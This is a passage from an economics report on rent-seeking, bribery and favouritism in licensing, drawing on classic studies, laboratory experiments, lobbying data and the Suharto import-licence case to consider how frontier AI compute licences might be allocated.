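A civil servant can take bribes. In *Corruption* (1993), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny treat a corrupt official as a monopolist who sells permits and, like any monopolist, may earn more by limiting the number he sells.

Suppose the law entitles every safe developer to a free licence. Five developers qualify, and the most they would pay in bribes is $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. If the official asks everyone for the same amount, he collects the most, $18 million, by asking for $6 million. Three developers pay and the other two go without, so a licence that the law grants to anyone who meets the safety standard is in practice capped at three holders.

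Suppose the official must pass a $3 million fee on each licence to the treasury. Selling three licences at $6 million each would leave him with $9 million, but selling two at $8 million each would leave him with $10 million, so he issues only two. In an earlier paper on socialist economies, Shleifer and Vishny similarly suggest that raising the official price of a good might reduce its supply. If the official can keep the fee by leaving sales off the books, he goes back to issuing three licences at $6 million each. Buyers then pay less than when he passed the fee on to the treasury, so they have no reason to report him.

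The official might not need a shortage if he could charge each developer the most it would pay. He would then issue all five licences and collect $30 million. Bargaining with each developer is easier when there are few applicants, but he would have to know what a licence was worth to each of them, and they would all have a reason to understate it.

A compute licence may be worth more to a developer when its rivals don't have one. If two developers would each pay an official $5 million when both get licences, but one would pay $12 million to be the only holder, the official earns $2 million more by refusing the other. He could easily call the refusal a safety decision, because few outsiders would be able to check whether it was.

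The size of the bribes also depends on how many officials must approve a licence. Suppose 12 developers would apply if there were no bribes, and each extra $1 million in bribes deters one of them. A single official would ask for $6 million, issue six licences and collect $36 million. If a developer needs one official's approval for its safety plan and another's for its chips, and each official sets his own bribe, each asks for $4 million. Developers then pay $8 million each, only four get licences, and the two officials together collect $32 million, so both developers and officials are worse off than with one corrupt official.

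If two officials could each issue the whole licence, applicants would go to whichever asked for the smaller bribe, and bribes would fall towards zero. This works well for passports, but a careless developer seeking a safety licence could go to whichever official asked fewer questions.

### The case for efficient bribery

Some economists have argued that bribery can improve on bad government. Nathaniel Leff wrote in 1964 that it could help development by giving businesses a say in policy where officials cared less about growth than businesses did. A related argument is that bribery allocates licences much as an auction would, except that the official keeps the proceeds. The firm that can make the most money from a licence can afford the largest bribe, so an official who accepts the largest bribe will choose the most productive firm.

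*An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery* (Lui 1985) compares bribes for a better place in a queue to prices, because they can reveal whose time is worth most. Suppose two developers are waiting for safety reviews that take a month each. A month's delay costs developer A $100 million and developer B $10 million. If B is ahead in the queue, swapping them saves $90 million overall, and A would gladly pay to move up.

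Lui (1985), in *An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery*, used a mathematical model to test whether officials would slow a queue down to make people pay more. Lui found that they need not, because an official who works faster can serve more people and collect more bribes.

That incentive depends on new applicants continuing to arrive. An official who reviews frontier training runs may see only a few applicants a year, and clearing the queue early would not bring him more, so he would do better to keep the queue long. *Licenses and Concessions*, a chapter from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, quotes an IMF official who warned that officials can delay a decision for months or even years to extract a bribe.

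The size of a bribe depends on an applicant's wealth as well as its urgency. In *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*, an early mathematical treatment, a customer's bribe rises with both. A large company that a delay would barely affect could therefore outbid a start-up that the same delay might ruin.

Anyone with the money can bid in an open auction, but bribes have to be secret, so an official will take them only from people he trusts not to expose him. A better developer that he doesn't know may never get the chance to offer one. If it did pay him and he chose someone else, it couldn't go to court. Shleifer and Vishny argue that this need for secrecy makes bribery much more harmful than a tax, because officials steer business towards whatever makes bribes easiest to hide.

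The argument that bribery is efficient is weakest for a licence meant to screen out dangerous applicants. Suppose a licence is worth $5 billion to each of two developers, and an honest review would pass the careful one 90 per cent of the time and the careless one 10 per cent of the time. Guaranteed approval is worth $0.5 billion more than an honest review to the careful developer, but $4.5 billion more to the careless one. The careless developer, which the review is meant to reject, will therefore offer the larger bribe.

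The official could also threaten to fail the careful developer unless it pays a bribe. A bonus for each refusal would make officials less willing to pass unsafe applicants for money, but would also make this threat more convincing.

### Krueger's dilemma

Honest officials still face the dilemma Krueger described. Restricting the contest openly favours one group, while leaving it open wastes more resources. Restricting entry might also save less than the contest formula predicts, because developers would compete earlier to get onto the list of eligible applicants. Even a neutral-sounding requirement, such as "experience of a previous frontier training run", would obviously favour particular companies.

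Krueger thought that open competition for rents could also do political damage, because people who see that the rich got their money through influence will come to distrust markets. They may then demand more government control, which creates more rents and more competition for them. The same cycle could occur in frontier AI if the public believed that licences went to the best-connected companies, whether or not that was true.

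### Favourites who spend nothing

Favouritism can be hardest to see when it is strongest. Suppose two developers compete for a $10 billion licence that is worth the same to both, but the official counts each dollar from one of them as if it were several:

| Weight on the favourite's dollar | Favourite's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5 billion |
| 9 | 90% | $1.8 billion |
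| 99 | 99% | $0.2 billion |

When everyone knows in advance which developer an official favours, the other developer gives up because it would almost certainly lose, and the favourite then needs to spend very little to win the licence. There may be no bribe either, if the official is repaying an old friend or hoping for a job. But society still loses if the other developer would have made better use of the licence.

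Khan (2000), in *Rent-Seeking as Process*, criticises economists for looking mainly at what people spend to get rents and neglecting which rents they get. He argues that successful East Asian economies had a good deal of corruption throughout their rapid growth, and that they did better than other countries mainly because their rents rewarded useful activities, such as learning new technologies. The safest AI developer and a relative of the minister could each get a compute licence after spending the same small amount on lobbying. Researchers who want to detect favouritism therefore have to compare the firms that got licences with similar firms that did not.

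## Laboratory experiments on contests and permits

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows exactly what the prize is worth and what every player spent trying to win it. Nobody has those figures for a real licence, so economists have paid people to play simplified versions of contests, permit markets and bribery.

### Spending more than the theory predicts

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory version of Tullock's contest in 1989. Each player received $12 and, in every round, competed against a randomly chosen opponent for an $8 prize. Both decided how much to spend, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In theory, each should have spent $2. They spent $2.24 on average, 12 per cent more.

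Later experiments mostly found much larger gaps. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of such contests and found that players spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent. Two players are predicted to spend half the value of the prize between them, and an excess of 72 per cent raises this to 86 per cent. With four players, it raises the total from 75 to 129 per cent, which is more than the prize is worth. In seven of the studies, players lost money on average, though they could have avoided this by spending nothing.

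The number of players matters a great deal. Lim, Matros and Turocy, whose experiment is among those in the review, varied it while keeping the prize at 1,000 points:

| Players | Average spending per player | Total spending | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 650 | 500 |
| 4 | 302 | 1,208 | 750 |
| 9 | 326 | 2,934 | 889 |

Players hardly changed their spending as the group grew from two to nine, although theory predicts that each would cut it from 250 points to about 99. If AI developers behaved the same way, opening a licence contest to extra applicants would be much more wasteful than Tullock's formula suggests. In other experiments, the excess over predicted spending increases less regularly, but across the 30 studies it does rise with the number of players.

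Not every kind of contest produces overspending. Sheremeta notes that overspending is also common in contests where the highest spender always wins, but that theory predicts average effort well in rank-order tournaments, which economists use to study competition for promotion at work.

### Mistakes, enjoyment and rivalry

One explanation for overspending is that players make mistakes. A completely confused player might pick any amount between zero and the whole endowment, so a bigger endowment leaves more room to overspend. Sheremeta tested this in four-player contests with a prize of 120, for which the predicted spending is 22.5 each. Players with an endowment of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players with 40 spent 21. Random choice would have given averages of 30 and 20. The players with 60 may also have spent more because they felt richer, which this experiment cannot rule out.

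Mistakes also cost players little. In Millner and Pratt's contest, a player who spends $3 against an opponent's $2 earns only 20 cents less on average than one who spends the correct $2. Because each round ends in a win or a loss, a player would need many rounds to notice the difference.

Some people simply like to win. Sheremeta asked players at the end of an experiment to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 per cent of them spent money on it. Those who did also tended to spend more on real prizes. A few may have been confused, or may have thought that the experimenter wanted them to bid. If winning is worth an extra *w* to each player on top of the prize *V*, the prediction for each of *n* players becomes

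$$x = \frac{(n-1)(V+w)}{n^2}$$

If contestants value winning itself at *w*, on top of the prize *V*, their spending exceeds the usual prediction by the fraction *w*/*V*. The enjoyment of winning would have to be worth 72 per cent of the prize to explain the median excess by itself. That is believable for a prize of $8 but very hard to believe for a licence worth $10 billion, where the enjoyment would have to be worth $7.2 billion.

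Rivalry is more likely to carry over to companies. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 per cent of players cared about finishing ahead of the others as well as about their own earnings. An AI developer might also have good commercial reasons to care about finishing ahead of its rivals.

People also tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. This could explain some overspending in big groups, where each player's chance is small. In a two-player contest, however, it should make people spend too little, so it cannot explain why pairs overspend.

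### From laboratory players to companies

Companies differ from laboratory players in ways that mostly suggest they would overspend less. For example, companies decide in groups, and Sheremeta and Zhang found that pairs of people deciding together spent 25 per cent less than individuals. The pairs would still have spent almost 50 per cent more than predicted, because the individuals had spent nearly twice the predicted amount.

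Average spending also usually falls as players gain experience over the rounds of an experiment, though it stays above the prediction. In a 60-round contest, Fallucchi and colleagues found that telling players what their rivals had spent reduced overspending in the long run. A developer that applied for one licence a year would get far less practice than those players did.

People are more careful with money they have earned than with money the experimenter has just given them, so companies, which spend their shareholders' money, might also be careful. However, some AI developers have budgets that are huge compared with the cost of an application, and Sheremeta found that overspending rises with the size of the endowment relative to the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), in *A Comment on the Endowment Effect*, re-analysed the same data and found support for a curve in which overspending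 rises and then falls as the endowment grows. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't clearly show how very rich applicants would behave.

Laboratory players can also keep the kind of truce that Lake and Linask modelled. Two contestants who are allowed to talk to each other usually cut their spending almost to zero. Facing the same opponents in every round has a weaker effect. Sheremeta's comparison of the 30 studies found slightly less overspending in that case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

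The rule for dividing the prize also affects how much players spend. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy compared a single-winner contest with one in which players shared the prize in proportion to what they spent. The theoretical prediction was the same for both, but players who shared the prize came closer to it and differed less from one another. Allocating compute permits in proportion to data-centre capacity would therefore probably waste about as much as the theory predicts, whereas a contest for a single licence might waste more.

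### Auctions and free permits

In most theory, who gets tradable permits at the start should not matter, because anyone who can make better use of a permit will buy it. Goeree, Palmer and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An experimental study of auctions versus grandfathering to assign pollution permits*. The experiment grew out of an argument over a cap on power-station emissions in the north-eastern United States. Holt (2016) reports in *Auctions with Consignment Sales of Free Allocations of Resource Rights and Permits* that industry representatives at a 2006 meeting said they would have to raise electricity prices if they had to buy permits at auction.

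Each laboratory market had 12 players. Six were high emitters, which could make a product for $4 to $8 a unit but needed two permits per unit. The other six were low emitters, which had costs of $8 to $12 but needed only one permit per unit. There were 18 permits, half as many as firms would have used without a cap, and theory predicted a permit price of $8. At that price, a high emitter with production costs of $6 would have a full cost of $22 a unit, compared with $18 for a low emitter with production costs of $10. Most production should therefore have moved to the low emitters.

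In one version, the experimenters gave 12 permits to the high emitters and six to the low emitters, as a formula based on past emissions would. But the low emitters needed 12 permits and the high emitters six. At the predicted product price of $21, customers would buy 15 units, and the only way to make 15 units with 18 permits is for low emitters to make 12 and high emitters three. In the other version, the experimenters auctioned all 18 permits. Players in both versions could then trade permits before selling their product, and they repeated the sequence for nine rounds.

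After the auction, low emitters held most of the permits and had little need to trade. After free allocation, trading only partly corrected the initial misallocation. High emitters held permits back, which kept prices high and left them with too many permits. Goeree and colleagues describe this as market power.

Free permits did not make the product cheaper. A firm that uses a permit gives up the money it could have got by selling it, so players who had paid nothing for their permits still added the full market value to their prices. Product prices were slightly lower after the auctions. The main difference was that free allocation gave recipients large windfall profits, which the auctions eliminated. If this held for compute permits, giving them away would enrich the developers that received them without making AI services cheaper.

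Other experiments have not always found that auctions do better. Botelho, Fernandes and Pinto (2010), in *Grandfathering vs. Auctioning in the EU ETS*, imitated the rules of the European Union's carbon market and found no significant difference in efficiency between auctions and free allocation. Camacho-Cuena, Requate and Waichman (2012), in *Investment Incentives Under Emission Trading*, also found the two equivalent, although the way players traded permits afterwards affected how efficiently they changed hands. The case against free allocation therefore depends largely on whether recipients will sell their permits. Frontier AI developers might be especially unwilling to sell, because the likely buyers are their competitors. Holt mentions the same reluctance among firms that hold radio spectrum.

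Holt describes a possible remedy, called consignment, in which firms receive permits free but must put them all into an auction. They collect the proceeds and buy back whatever they need. Firms with many permits to sell might, however, bid to push up the price. In an initial pair of laboratory sessions, one with consignment and one without, consignment brought auction prices close to the predicted level and moved more production to low emitters, with no clear sign of manipulation. These results are not conclusive because there were only two sessions.

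### Bribes and staff rotation

Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner designed a two-player bribery game in which the instructions called the participants only player 1 and player 2. Player 1 represents a firm and can offer player 2, who represents an official, up to nine points. Making an offer costs the firm two points. If the official accepts, she receives three times the amount offered, and there is a 0.3 per cent chance that both players lose everything they have earned in the experiment.

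The official then makes either an honest or a corrupt decision. An honest decision gives the firm and the official 36 points each. A corrupt decision gives the firm 56 points and the official 30, and takes three points from each of the 16 other people in the room. With a bribe of six points, a corrupt decision leaves the firm and the official with 48 points each. Together they gain 24 points compared with an honest decision and no bribe, while the other 16 people lose 48 in total.

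An official who cared only about money would take the bribe and then decide honestly, which would earn her another six points. Firms would foresee this and offer nothing. In practice, many officials favoured the firms that bribed them. The harm to other players had almost no effect on what people did, but the small risk of losing everything made bribery significantly less frequent.

The German government was planning at the time to move officials regularly between sensitive posts. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea by comparing pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds with players who met a randomly chosen partner in each round:

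| | Same partner throughout | New random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 points | 1.65 points |
| Share of decisions that were corrupt | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation reduced bribes by 44 per cent and corrupt decisions by two thirds. Corrupt decisions fell further than bribes because officials who received a bribe became less likely to decide in the firm's favour. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, so officials had less reason to help them.

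Later experiments support the effect of staff rotation on officials more clearly than its effect on firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and that German players in the role of firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed in advance to reciprocating a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

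Who designs the checks also matters. In an experiment on embezzlement, Boly and Gillanders (2018) let players in the role of officials set the probability of detection. Even players who were not corrupt chose a lower probability when it would apply to themselves. A licensing agency that wrote its own anti-corruption rules might also make detection less likely.

Companies that deal with one agency for years resemble Abbink's fixed pairs, so the bribery experiments may be more relevant to compute licences than contests between strangers are. But the game omits the drawbacks of rotating officials. An official who has just arrived from another department has to learn the job, and may miss a fault in a training plan that her predecessor would have caught.

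The effect might also be weaker in a small agency. Abbink divided the players into groups so that each firm met only three different officials, but he did not tell them this because he wanted them to think there were more. If a real agency had only three people able to judge a frontier training run, every developer would know their names and expect to meet each of them again soon.

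## Estimates of what licence rents are worth

Economists usually have to infer the value of a real licence from prices. Their best-known estimates put the rents from import licences and similar controls at between 7 and 45 per cent of a country's income. These estimates measure how much there was to compete for. It is much harder to find out how much people spent competing, and the political spending in public records is tiny compared with the rents.

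### Measuring the price gap

Economists estimate the rent on import licences by subtracting the landed cost, which is the foreign price plus shipping, insurance, duties and port charges, from the domestic wholesale price. They then subtract a trader's normal storage costs, transport costs and profit, and multiply the remainder by the quantity imported.

Suppose an AI chip lands in a country for $30,000 and sells there for $50,000, and a dealer normally needs $5,000 to handle it. A licence to import one chip is then worth $15,000, and licences for 100,000 chips are worth $1.5 billion. Import duties count as a cost because they go to the treasury.

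Comparing domestic and foreign prices works better for chips than for training runs, because nobody buys training runs abroad and resells them at home. If compute permits were tradable, their market price would measure the rent directly. Otherwise, an analyst would have to estimate how much more a developer earned with a permit than without one, mostly from the developer's own figures.

### Turkey in 1968

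Krueger had unusually good data for Turkey. Ahmet Aker of Robert College gave her prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of the country's imports. The calculation, in millions of Turkish lira (TL), runs as follows:

| Item | TL million |
|---|---|
| Cost of the goods on arrival, before duties | 547 |
| Landed cost, including duties and charges | 1,443 |
| Landed cost plus a 50% markup for wholesalers | 2,164 |
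| Actual wholesale value | 3,568 |
| Value of the import licences | 1,404 |

Turkey's import licences were worth about 2.6 times the pre-duty cost of the goods. Imports at that cost came to 6 per cent of national income, so the rents were about 15 per cent of gross national product (GNP).

The 50 per cent markup is an assumption. If wholesalers needed 100 per cent, the licences in the sample were worth TL 682 million, and the national figure falls to about 7.5 per cent. Krueger also scaled up from a tenth of imports to all of them, although *Microeconomic Effects of the Trade Regime* (Krueger 1974) reports that licence premiums in the late 1960s varied enormously between types of goods. If licences for the other nine tenths were worth half as much relative to the cost of the goods, the total would be about 8.5 per cent. The rents would still be very large after either correction alone.

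### India in 1964

For India, Krueger added up rents from five sources, using whatever evidence she could find for each:

| Source of rent | Rs million | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 10,271 | 75% of the value of imports |
| Controlled goods such as steel, cement and cars | 3,000 | The lower of another author's two estimates |
| Railways | 602 | Commissions on purchases and unofficial loading fees |
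| Credit rationing | 407 | A bank rate of 6% against an assumed market rate of at least 8% |
| Public investment | 365 | An official committee's minimum estimate of losses, 5% |
| Total | 14,645 | 7.3% of national income |

Import licences account for 70 per cent of the total, or about 5 per cent of national income. Krueger left out licences to build factories because she had no sound basis for valuing them, so the total may be too low.

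The import figure rests on a statement by the Santhanam Committee, a government inquiry into corruption, that import licences were worth 100 to 500 per cent of their face value. Krueger used 75 per cent to be cautious. At 100 per cent, total rents would have been 9 per cent of national income, and at 500 per cent, 36 per cent. Because its largest component is so uncertain, the estimate shows only that Indian rents were large.

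The 75 per cent has some independent support. Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki (1975), in *Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth*, estimated how far Indian prices exceeded world prices in 69 industries. They found an average gap of 129 per cent for 1963–65, with a range from zero for food grains to more than 600 per cent for silk. Part of the average gap was presumably ordinary duty, and they warn that the market premiums behind such estimates "can be very unreliable".

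The estimate excludes the official figures for factory capacity because firms exaggerated what their factories could produce in order to get more import licences. The agency that compiled the figures also regulated the licences, so its officials resisted recognising new capacity that would have entitled a firm to more licences. A government that allocated compute permits by data-centre capacity could make its capacity statistics unreliable in the same way.

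### From rents to social cost

The highest estimate is in Mohammad and Whalley's *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), which puts the cost of Indian rent-seeking at 30 to 45 per cent of GNP in 1980–81. The estimate covers controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as on foreign trade, so it doesn't show that the problem had grown fivefold since 1964. Mohammad and Whalley valued the rents but assumed full dissipation rather than measuring it.

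Krueger was more careful. She wrote that her figures measured the extra loss to society "if one believes that there is competition for the rents", and that the degree of competition was difficult, if not impossible, to observe. Other writers have often dropped the condition. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) complains of articles that credit her with showing that rent-seeking used up 7.3 per cent of Turkish income. She had shown only what the licences were worth, which the post describes as an upper bound on rent-seeking. (The post repeats a slip of its own, since the 7.3 per cent was for India.)

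Overspending or the diversion of talent could push the loss above even that bound, but most of the theory points to a loss smaller than the rent. Turkey's licence rents were an estimated 15 per cent of GNP. If five equal firms had competed for each licence under Tullock's formula, they would have spent 12 per cent of GNP at *r* = 1 and 6 per cent at *r* = 0.5.

Turkey's rules also restricted competition. According to Krueger's study of Turkey, each firm in most of the new manufacturing industries had an import quota in proportion to its capacity. Firms had good reason to apply to expand, because those that didn't could expect a smaller share. But most new factories needed imported machinery, and officials generally refused permission to import it if the industry already had idle capacity. This limited how many factories firms could build to win licences, though they could still spend money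 trying to persuade the officials.

Few studies directly measure what people spend on rent-seeking. *The social cost of contestable benefits* attributes this to a lack of data and notes that people deny having sought rents. Del Rosal (2011), in *The Empirical Measurement of Rent-Seeking Costs*, surveyed the indirect methods that economists use instead. Some look at changes in public spending or at the size of government transfers. Others count lawyers, or check whether a capital city has more expensive restaurants and golf courses than one would expect, because people who want favours entertain officials there. However, a capital may have such restaurants for other reasons, and most lawyers do not lobby.

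A later review, *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019), concludes that nobody should assume complete dissipation without further explanation, because the studies that examine the question find that dissipation is far from complete. The large percentages for India and Turkey are therefore best read as the value of the licence rents rather than the amount spent seeking them.

### Tullock's puzzle

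In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while the government controlled spending and regulations worth hundreds of billions. If companies could buy policy, they seemed to be paying far less than it was worth.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained three decades later. Defence firms and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, a year in which the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Most of that $134 billion paid for real goods, so it greatly overstates the rent. The sugar subsidy is a clearer case because it transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to producers after Congress voted to keep it in 1985. The industry contributed $192,000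 that year. An earlier study estimated that without those contributions the subsidy would have lost by 210 votes to 203, instead of winning by 267 to 146.

Companies put much less money into politics than one would expect at that rate of return. Forty per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the body through which a company's staff could give to candidates. Only 4 per cent of such committees' contributions to congressional candidates were close to the $10,000 legal limit.

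Ansolabehere and colleagues think the main reason is that contributions usually buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three quarters of the estimates contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, the effect disappeared once they compared each member's own voting record over time. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican, by contrast, moved a district's score on a business group's 0-to-100 scale by more than 30 points.

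Politicians can also raise money from individuals, who gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. These gifts averaged $115, too little for a donor to expect a subsidy in return. Ansolabehere and colleagues compare them to charitable donations, which people make because they care about the cause or because a friend asked. As that explanation predicts, campaign spending has kept pace with national income since 1912. In elections for state governor, it rose with personal income but not with government spending.

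Some companies that give strategically may only want a meeting. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what their committees gave to candidates, so most of the effort doesn't appear in the campaign figures. Companies also have a reason to let others pay, because a sugar subsidy, for example, helps every sugar producer, including those that gave nothing. *The social cost of contestable benefits* argues that this free-riding reduces the losses from rent-seeking in rich democracies.

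This last explanation would only partly apply to AI. Developers might underspend on a campaign for a compute cap that would protect all of them, because each could leave the work to the others. But if the government awarded a single licence to a named developer, the winner would keep the whole benefit and would have no reason to underspend. Political spending on general AI policy is therefore a poor guide to what companies would spend on lobbying for an individual licence.

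The puzzle does not refute Krueger either. The Indian firms that built factories to get import licences were spending heavily on rent-seeking, and none of that spending would have appeared in a record of campaign contributions.

### What AI and chip companies report

Companies that lobby the American federal government must report what they spend each quarter. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI all set records in the third quarter of 2026:

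| Company | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | about $2.7 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | less than $3.53 million | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

The latest quarterly lobbying figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the 2025 totals for Nvidia and OpenAI, and PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. By then, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's half-year figure combines a first-quarter total from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the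 large technology companies, with the growth rate Infobae reports.

These totals are uncertain. The three companies' latest filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts about $7.5 million for the same quarter. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Infobae also puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, not $4.9 million.

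Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta reported $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight. Issue One (2026), which campaigns for political reform, counted $41.8 million in spending by 11 large companies and their trade associations in the first half of the year, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

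Election spending is now larger than any of these. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by November 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). It generally opposes AI regulation, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. An affiliate announced a further $10 million of advertising for a single federal standard that would override state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own. By April 2026, the industry had paid super PACs more than $190 million for the midterm elections, according to Tech Oversight.

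In 2000, all political action committees together spent about $20 million on independent campaigning of this kind. Tullock's puzzle is therefore weaker for AI companies today than it was for the industries that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied, although spending is still small relative to what is at stake. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimates that export restrictions cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales to China. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending in 2025 was about 0.01 per cent of that amount. Sales are not rent, but if only a tenth of them were extra profit, the lobbying would still be only about 0.1 per cent of that profit.

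### What the reports leave out

A lobbying report lists the topics a company lobbied on and the total it spent. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that it doesn't show which side the company took on a bill or whether it got what it wanted. Much of the money also has nothing to do with licences. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's online safety and data centres' electricity costs as well as export controls, and OpenAI's covers copyright, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

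Some lobbying may even benefit the public, if a company is arguing against a harmful rule or for a useful safety standard. PYMNTS quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who says the companies want to deter regulation and win government support. The same article lists rules for releasing new models among the companies' main concerns, after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity. Officials' goodwill is worth money to companies when those officials can stop a product launch, even without a formal licence.

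Federal lobbying reports omit other costs. Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump several times in 2025, but the value of such access isn't recorded in a filing. The reports also exclude lobbying of state governments, jobs for former officials, and factories built in politically useful places. Under a compute cap, a developer's accounts would list the engineers who prepared an application as research staff and a data centre built to win permits as an ordinary investment. To measure how much of the rent developers were using up, the licensing body would have to make every applicant, including unsuccessful ones, record the staff time and money it spent on applying.

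## Studies of who receives licences and exemptions

Lobbying records show what companies spend, but not whether the right ones win. To find that out, economists have compared people and firms that received a government permission with similar ones that did not, studying import licences in Indonesia, tariff exemptions in the United States, clothing quotas in China and driving licences in Delhi. The Indonesian and American evidence is mostly about whether connections help an applicant win, while the Chinese and Indian evidence is more about the harm done when the wrong applicant wins.

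### Why connected firms might win

If officials give a licence to 10 per cent of all applicants but to 40 per cent of those whose owners know the minister, the gap could have several causes. The most obvious is that the minister looks after his friends. Another is that people who run good companies tend to meet ministers, so an official who didn't know who the minister's friends were might have picked the same firms. The connected firms may also be richer and able to pay for better applications.

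The right reform, if any, depends on which explanation is correct. If the minister favours his friends, someone else should allocate the licences. If rich firms win because they hire better lawyers, a shorter application form might help more. If connected firms are the most competent, the licences are already going to the right firms.

Researchers can partly control for better lawyers by comparing firms of similar size. Managers' competence is harder to control for, because no survey measures it. The most convincing evidence comes from connections that a firm did nothing to earn.

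### The president's family

Under President Suharto, Indonesia let only licensed firms import certain goods, 650 of them in 1991 and 197 by 1997. Firms usually applied on a two-page form, but officials could approve or refuse as they pleased. Of 20 firms that made powdered, condensed or preserved milk, only eight were approved importers. One of them belonged to Bimantara Citra, a conglomerate owned by Suharto's son, and had licences for 12 ingredients. Some competitors had licences for three or four, and others had none. They had to buy from Bimantara or use Indonesian substitutes that cost more or were worse.

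Mobarak and Purbasari (2005), in *Political Trade Protection in Developing Countries*, used share prices to identify firms with political connections. On 15 days between 1994 and 1997, a newspaper reported bad news about Suharto's health. In July 1996, for example, Indonesians learned that he was going to Germany for a medical check-up. Bimantara's shares fell 3.6 per cent that day, while the whole exchange fell 0.9 per cent. Investors evidently thought the company would do worse without him.

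The share prices of 29 of 285 listed firms fell significantly on such days. Mobarak and Purbasari looked up who ran those 29 firms and which other companies belonged to the same business groups, which gave them 237 connected firms among 22,386 Indonesian manufacturers.

Only 1.5 per cent of the manufacturers held an import licence. Connected firms were 15.7 percentage points more likely to hold one than unconnected firms in the same industry and province with similar production, profits and ownership. Larger firms were also more likely to hold one, but there was no sign that more productive firms were. This makes it unlikely that a connection was just a sign of competence.

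The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method and on who counts as connected:

| Which firms count as connected | Statistical model | Extra chance of a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Identified from share prices | Linear | 21.6 points |
| Identified from share prices | Probit | 5.8 points |
| A member of Suharto's family helps to manage the firm | Probit | 8.9 points |
| The firm belongs to a group owned by Suharto's family | Probit | 3.8 points |
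| The firm belongs to a group owned by his blood relatives | Probit | 4.8 points |

All these estimates come from industries with at least one licence holder, where 3.5 per cent of firms had a licence. In the linear model, a connection adds the same number of percentage points to every firm's chance of having a licence, but in the probit model it can add less for firms that had almost no chance, as most small firms probably did. Even by the lowest estimate, a connection roughly doubles the average firm's chance.

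The share-price method could mislead if causation ran backwards. Investors might have sold a firm's shares because the next president might cancel its licence, even if its owners had never met Suharto. A firm could also acquire a connection in order to get licences. Barito Pacific, for instance, brought in one of Suharto's daughters 16 years after its founding. Firms can't acquire blood ties this way, so the estimate for blood relatives is the best evidence that connections caused approvals. However, it is less precise because it rests on only about 40 firms.

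The weakest point is that the licence records come from 2000, two years after Suharto resigned, while most of the data on firms come from 1997. If the new government had already taken licences away from his associates, connections must have mattered more under Suharto than these estimates suggest.

Industries with connected firms did not have noticeably higher tariffs. A tariff protects every producer in an industry and its rate is public, whereas a licence can go to a single firm, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why another was refused. Favouritism in compute licensing would likewise be easier to hide in individual approvals than in a published fee or threshold.

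### Donations and American tariffs

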